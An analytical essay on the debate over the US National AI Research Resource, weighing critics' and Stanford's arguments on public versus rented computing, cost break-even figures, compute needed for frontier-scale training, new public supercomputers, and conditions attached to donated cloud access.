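Their first concern was that the money would go to the large technology companies. They saw no way in the short or medium term to provide computing on this scale without these companies, which supply the software and working environment as well as the machines. The NAIRR would therefore have to license its infrastructure from the same companies whose dominance had prompted it. In FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*, AI Now's co-founder Meredith Whittaker called this "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech". She said that only the largest companies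 could afford the hundreds of engineers needed to run such systems, and that even the CIA rented from Amazon.

AI Now and Data & Society's second argument was that access to computing does not give researchers control over the technology. A professor with free cloud credits can run a larger experiment, but the cloud company still designs the tools, sets the prices and decides what to build next. The two groups expected the NAIRR to make these companies harder to regulate, because it would direct more public money to them and make research more dependent on their systems. They also thought it would push academics further towards AI that needs enormous amounts of data and computing, which suits the companies that have both.

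The call for a pause rested mainly on privacy. The NAIRR was supposed to open government data to researchers. The groups saw no established way to do this safely and wanted the Task Force to recommend stopping until there was one. Solving the privacy problem would not have met their objection to the computing, and they proposed spending the money differently. They suggested that NSF fund scholarships for underrepresented students, place social scientists who study technology in federal agencies, and hold public forums where people affected by AI could influence its use. They also wanted NSF to stop companies from jointly funding its AI research institutes.

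The claim that no independent computing was possible goes too far. In 2021 Oak Ridge already had Summit, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, and NSF was paying for others at universities. The groups did not explain why the government couldn't build more such machines. They had a better point about software, since most AI researchers on public machines use tools such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which came from Facebook and Google. But both are open source, so a university can keep using and changing its copy whatever the companies decide.

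After the pilot opened, Sarah Myers West, who had signed the 2021 comments, described the full NAIRR in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) as essentially a set of licensing contracts for cloud companies, with part of the money passing on to NVIDIA for chips. Her description overstates the companies' role in the Task Force's plan, which let universities and national laboratories compete for the same awards. She was right that donated access often has conditions, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges to the pilot did.

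Myers West also rejected "democratizing" AI as a goal. She preferred to ask who benefits from the investment and whether AI is the right solution to a given problem. Giving universities more computing would not settle that, whoever owned the machines.

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) also complain in *Artificial Power* that the NAIRR began as a counterweight to concentrated power in the AI industry, but that Biden's 2024 national security memorandum recast it as a way to compete with other countries. They compare government support for AI more generally to an industry bailout. They thank Sitaraman, among others, for contributions and feedback. He and AI Now agree about much of the problem, but he wants the government to build its own AI, while AI Now is much less sure that anyone should be building more of it.

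### The Stanford reply

The Stanford authors responded in an opinion article in The Hill, *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?* They told people worried about corporate power over AI research, "We're already there." New AI PhDs were by then twice as likely to join a company as a university, and companies can veto or ignore their own researchers' work. They argued that leaving universities without computing would increase the companies' lead, while the NAIRR would let more people outside the industry examine and audit AI systems.

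Their example was Facebook, which had dismissed internal research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. The example doesn't fit the argument very well, because outsiders repeating that work would have needed Facebook's data, or access to its users, much more than GPUs. The argument is more convincing for research on the models themselves, which university groups often lack the computing power to do.

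Ho and colleagues had already pointed out in the white paper that public ownership would still send money to the industry. The government would buy chips from a concentrated market and would probably hire a large technology company to build the machine. This partly supports AI Now's claim that the companies would profit either way, although a company paid to build a machine doesn't normally control who uses it afterwards.

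The white paper also conceded that the NAIRR would not "categorically prevent or shift the centralization of power within the tech industry", and treated antitrust law as a separate question that deserved its own proposals. Stanford HAI (2025), the institute behind the white paper, was later less cautious in its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan, saying that fully funding the NAIRR would help to "prevent AI development from becoming overly concentrated within a few dominant corporations".

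### Objections to the spending

The article in The Hill also replied to unnamed "free marketeers" who supposedly wanted universities to rely entirely on credits from private companies. No prominent free-market group seems to have led a campaign against the NAIRR, and two organisations that might have been sceptical supported it. ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank, endorsed the Task Force's goals, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) backed a "federated, hybrid" resource that would include clouds. Google, IBM, Anthropic and Amazon later asked the Trump administration for more research funding and partnerships with government, according to Washington Technology's *Industry calls for more research funding, public-private partnerships* (2025).

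The free-market position has some merit because companies have donated computing and taxpayers don't have to buy machines that may soon be out of date. But donors can stop giving, and several of the pilot's cloud providers were already on pause in 2025.

The Stanford authors defended public spending with the example of satellite images. The US Geological Survey charged about $600 per image until it made them free in 2008. Researchers then used them to study subjects including global warming and poverty, with estimated benefits of $3 billion to $4 billion a year. This is good evidence for opening government data, which costs little to copy. Computing is different, because an hour of computer time that one team uses is not available to another.

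### Who had an interest

Stanford lobbied for the law that created the Task Force. Russell Wald, one of the white paper's authors, lobbied Congress and built the coalition that supported the law. Fei-Fei Li, co-director of the institute that commissioned the paper, gave a guest lecture to the class that researched it and then sat on the Task Force.

The institute received money and cloud computing from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others. Daniel Ho's laboratory had also received cloud credits, and Jennifer King had earlier received research gifts from Facebook, Mozilla and Accenture. The white paper discloses all of this and says that no donor took part in the work. It found renting more expensive in the long run and proposed a public alternative, so its conclusions don't closely follow the donors' interests. Stanford's researchers could expect to benefit from the NAIRR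 under either arrangement.

Andrew Moore defended the use of several commercial clouds while he was both a Google executive and a member of the Task Force. The critics also had something to gain, because AI Now and Data & Society wanted NSF to fund the kind of social research they do themselves. They had also been involved in the process, since people from both groups attended the Stanford team's feedback session in August 2021, two months before they asked the Task Force to change course.

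### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement over ownership is about facts, though evidence about computers can't settle whether the country should want more AI research. The Stanford authors and Google disagree about whether a busy public machine is cheaper than a rented one once the government has paid for staff, electricity and replacements. Whittaker and Lockwood doubt that public institutions could build and run enough computing for AI research, while Sitaraman and Pascal want them to do far more than that. It is hardest to measure whether companies that provide computing influence what researchers study or publish, and whether a public machine full of NVIDIA chips would make researchers any more independent.

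## What the evidence says about cost, scale and independence

Whether owning or renting computers is cheaper depends mostly on how busy they are. Renting costs more per hour because the price has to cover the cloud company's profit and idle machines, but an owner keeps paying even when nobody is using the computers.

The break-even point is the share of the year that a machine must be in use for the two to cost the same:

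break-even use = yearly cost of owning ÷ (rental price per hour × 8,760 hours)

Suppose a university buys a server with eight H100 GPUs for $300,000 and keeps it for six years. If running it costs 20 percent of the purchase price each year, the limit in the Task Force's rule of thumb, owning it costs $110,000 a year.

Rental prices for the same chip vary widely. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives two figures for mid-October, one from completed deals and one from advertisements. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (Sochat and Milroy, 2025) lists what Amazon charged for an eight-GPU server.

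| Rental price | Per GPU-hour | Server for a full year | Break-even use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed deals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $192,000 | 57% |
| Median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | $247,000 | 44% |
| Amazon, reserved in advance, 2025 | $3.93 | $276,000 | 40% |
| Amazon, lowest on-demand price, 2025 | $6.88 | $482,000 | 23% |

University supercomputers can usually exceed these thresholds because they keep a queue of jobs waiting. The queue delays researchers' work, which is a particular problem before a deadline. Clouds don't always avoid this wait. Sochat and Milroy, who work at Lawrence Livermore, describe a study that ran up a $4,000 charge while waiting for machines that never became available. They also point out that research groups depend on one-off grants and can't easily sign the one- or three-year contracts that lower the price. A national programme could sign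 those contracts for them, which is a good argument for brokered access over giving each group money for the cloud.

Whether owning saves money also depends on future rental prices. The server in the example costs about $1.57 per GPU-hour at full use. If rents fell below that and stayed there, owning the server would cost the university more than renting, however busy it was. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in late November 2026, so this is a real risk for anyone buying now.

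### Stanford's 2021 estimate

Ho and colleagues compared the five-year cost of the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge, which has 27,648 GPUs, with the cost of renting the same number from Amazon. They estimated Summit's cost at $192 million, using the limits in the government's 2014 request for bids. For Amazon, they took the cheapest public price plan and subtracted 10 percent, a discount one major university had negotiated.

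With constant use, Amazon cost about $1.4 billion, 7.5 times as much as Summit. With use that rose and fell each day, it cost 2.8 times as much. The second case had every machine running for 8.4 hours a day, five days a week, and off for the remaining three-quarters of the week, so the result is quite favourable to owning.

The comparison's costs for Summit cover construction, engineering, maintenance and interest, but not electricity or the staff who run it. Replacing the maintenance figure with the Task Force's 20 percent a year would raise Summit's cost to about $330 million and cut the two ratios to roughly 4.3 and 1.6. A customer spending $1.4 billion on cloud computing could also expect a discount of more than 10 percent. Ho and colleagues cite a Canadian analysis that found commercial clouds 4 to 10 times as expensive as owning and operating clusters, which suggests that the comparison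 is right about which option costs less. But the comparison uses 2017 chips and 2021 prices, so its figures are of little use for a decision today.

### The price implied by the Task Force's plan

The NAIRR Task Force never published a price per hour, but its figures imply one. The first round of awards, $750 million over six years, was meant to supply about a third of the final capacity, which matches the 48 to 60 million node-hours planned for the opening. If the node-hours figure is annual, the cost is $2.10 to $2.60 per node-hour, or about $0.50 to $0.65 per GPU-hour.

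The Task Force didn't say that the 48 to 60 million node-hours were yearly, but that is the most natural reading, because it counted large projects per year in the same passage. If the figure were the total for six years, each GPU-hour would cost more than $3, and renting an H100 in October 2026 would have been cheaper.

On the yearly reading, renting an H100 cost four to five times as much as the Task Force's planned GPU-hour. But an H100 does at least twice the work of the chips universities were buying when the Task Force wrote, so the gap for equal work is closer to twofold. Inflation since 2022 narrows it a little more. The $750 million also had to pay for data and training, which makes the planned computing look more expensive than it was, but the Task Force hoped to include some existing machines at no extra cost, which makes it look cheaper.

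The Stanford paper was probably right that a busy public machine costs less than a rented one. At 2026 prices, though, the advantage is far less than 7.5 to 1, and it disappears if the machine sits idle about half the time.

### Computing for one leading model

At full capacity, the plan would have let up to 120 teams a year each train a model the size of GPT-3, while also serving 75,000 ordinary users. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take as much computing as about 320 GPT-3 runs, or more than two and a half years of the allowance for large projects.

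In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a figure that helps outsiders judge how large that is. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. That total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there noted that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

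The figure of two and a half years is also out of date, because the Task Force assumed slow chips. It allowed roughly 600,000 node-hours for each GPT-3 run, which implies about 35 trillion operations per second for each GPU. An H100 can perform around 400 trillion per second in a well-run training job. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million GPU-hours, which would have cost $190 million at October's rental price. The Task Force proposed spending about twice that on resource providers every year.

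A fully funded NAIRR could therefore have paid for a training run as large as those behind most of the year's Claude models, though it would have had to give up much of its other work. The pilot could not have done such a run, because its roughly 1,360 H100 and Grace Hopper chips would need almost six years, even if they did nothing else and one fast network connected them all.

Such a run also doesn't suit the way the Task Force planned to buy machines. Finishing it in three months would take about 32,000 H100s in one place. The plan capped the hardware in each award at about $90 million, enough for 2,400 at the price in the earlier example. Buying 32,000 would cost $1.2 billion, and the NAIRR would then have to keep them in use for years. Renting is more attractive for a single job of this size, if a company will lease that many connected GPUs for only three months.

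Computing alone would not give a university a model as good as Claude. Kaplan writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and companies keep many of those algorithms secret. He still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, partly because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

### Who has the computers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected data on about 500 systems worldwide and found that companies' share of the systems' total computing performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The data covered only a minority of the world's AI computing. Companies have more reason than governments to keep their systems secret, so the true private share could be higher.

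Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together use less than half of the world's AI computing. Much of the rest belongs to companies that might rent it to a research programme. Epoch AI also expects the leading developers' share to grow, which could leave less for everyone else.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. All the federally supported machines in the pilot together are equivalent to fewer than 2,500 H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, if a programme added the same amount of computing every year, its share of new capacity would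 fall by about 60 percent annually.

Companies produced more than 90 percent of the notable models of 2025 in Stanford's AI Index, as Klosowski (2026) points out in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*. That figure counts only models, though, and most university research doesn't aim to produce one.

### What researchers say they lack

In *"The Main Resource is the Human"*, Musser, Gelles and colleagues (2023) asked more than 400 AI researchers what held back their work. Respondents were held back more by a shortage of people than by a shortage of computing, and more of them would have spent extra money on hiring than on machines. Those who already used the most computing were the most worried about running short of it.

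The survey came before most of the boom that followed ChatGPT. Some researchers may also have stopped considering projects they could not run. A professor who has only had four GPUs chooses questions that four GPUs can answer, and may then report having enough.

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) found more dissatisfaction in a much smaller survey of 50 academics at 35 institutions. About 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. The paper also found that careful choice of settings could make up for much of the shortage of GPUs. It estimated that four GPUs could train a language model with a billion parameters in 18 days, whereas the model's developers had used 64 GPUs for three days.

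The surveys offer more support for a NAIRR that serves many modest projects than for one built around a giant training run. They also suggest that free computing would achieve less if NSF cut the grants that pay for students and staff, as it began to do in 2025.

### The new public machines

The Department of Energy has by far the largest plans. In October 2025 it announced two machines with NVIDIA and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago: Solstice, with 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, and Equinox, with 10,000. It also planned two machines at Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery, with AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, and put the department in charge. The San Diego centre says its Operations Center is aligned with the mission because it will give more researchers access to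 computing and data, according to Bruch.

If one Blackwell GPU does the work of a little over two H100s, Solstice could complete 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. It would then roughly match xAI's Colossus, the largest company cluster of early 2025, which had 200,000 older chips. By autumn 2026, the largest AI data centre was Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus.

However, these machines are not clear examples of public ownership. Under the AMD deal, according to an official quoted in Reuters' *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership with AMD* (2025), the department would host the computers, the companies would supply the machines and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power. The department also said industry would invest in Solstice. A university researcher might get time on such a machine, but the companies that paid for it would also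 have a claim on it.

Horizon, the main computer of NSF's new facility in Texas, is much closer to public ownership. NSF pays for it and the Texas Advanced Computing Center runs it, although a private company, Sabey, provides the data centre that houses it. Under the usual grant rules the University of Texas would hold title, but NSF sometimes keeps title to large facilities. Researchers across the country, in any field of science, can apply for time, so AI projects will compete with work in fields such as weather and astrophysics.

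Horizon's design includes about 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, one twenty-fifth as many as Solstice. It would need more than ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations if it did nothing else. Horizon is large for a university machine, and provides more than the whole pilot had in January 2026, but it is much smaller than the systems the leading companies use.

The department's older supercomputers are better evidence that the government can own big machines. Frontier at Oak Ridge has about 38,000 GPUs and Aurora at Argonne has more than 60,000. Outside scientists win time on both through open competitions. Aurora also supports the warnings about delay. It was due to start running in 2018, but Intel, which supplied the processors, changed the design and then fell behind. Argonne opened it to researchers in January 2025.

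The government can own and run tens of thousands of GPUs, contrary to what AI Now and Data & Society suggested in 2021. It has not yet shown that it can do so at the size and pace of the leading AI companies without money from those companies. Frontier and Aurora also don't show that it can run a service for tens of thousands of users, many of them beginners, because both mainly serve a limited number of very large projects.

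### Conditions on donated access

Some of the pilot's donors openly limited their gifts to certain subjects, such as safety research for OpenAI and climate for Anthropic. Both companies' standard terms also forbid customers from using their services to build competing models.

These conditions affect access to models more than access to machines. A researcher who rents a bare server can load any openly released model, alter it and publish the results. A researcher with credits for a company's own model, such as Claude, usually can't see inside it, so the credits are less useful than a rented GPU for interpretability research. The company can also change the model or close the account.

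*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that company terms discourage independent safety testing. Researchers who probe a model for dangerous behaviour can break rules written to stop misuse, and then risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but they choose who gets in. The paper isn't about the NAIRR, but it gives good reason to worry about research that depends on a company's permission.

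There is no public evidence that a donor blocked, altered or steered a NAIRR project, but nobody seems to have looked systematically, so the lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring. Companies could influence research without refusing any project, by making some topics cheaper to study. OpenAI's credits did that for safety research, which many of its critics also want studied more.

Sochat and Milroy say that a cloud company that gives credits to a research group can also expect the group to become a paying customer later. Leaving can be expensive because cloud companies charge heavily for taking data out. The Task Force planned to reduce this problem with a standard software package that would run on every provider's machines. But it was also willing to give donors something in return, such as time on the NAIRR or help with recruiting.

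Public owners have their own priorities. Klosowski, who founded an AI infrastructure venture, thinks a university that lends its computers should be able to put its own researchers first and restrict the kinds of work it accepts. The best-documented change in the pilot's research priorities came from the government, when NSF dropped the environment from its focus areas after the change of administration. Public ownership of the computers would not have protected researchers from that change.

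The Task Force wanted the Operating Entity to keep data on both refused and successful requests, and an outside evaluator to compare the NAIRR's results with what would have happened without it. NSF could still do a version of this with the pilot's records by comparing how often agency-supported and industry-supported projects published findings unwelcome to the donors. The two groups chose different resources for their own reasons, so the comparison would need to match projects by subject and size.
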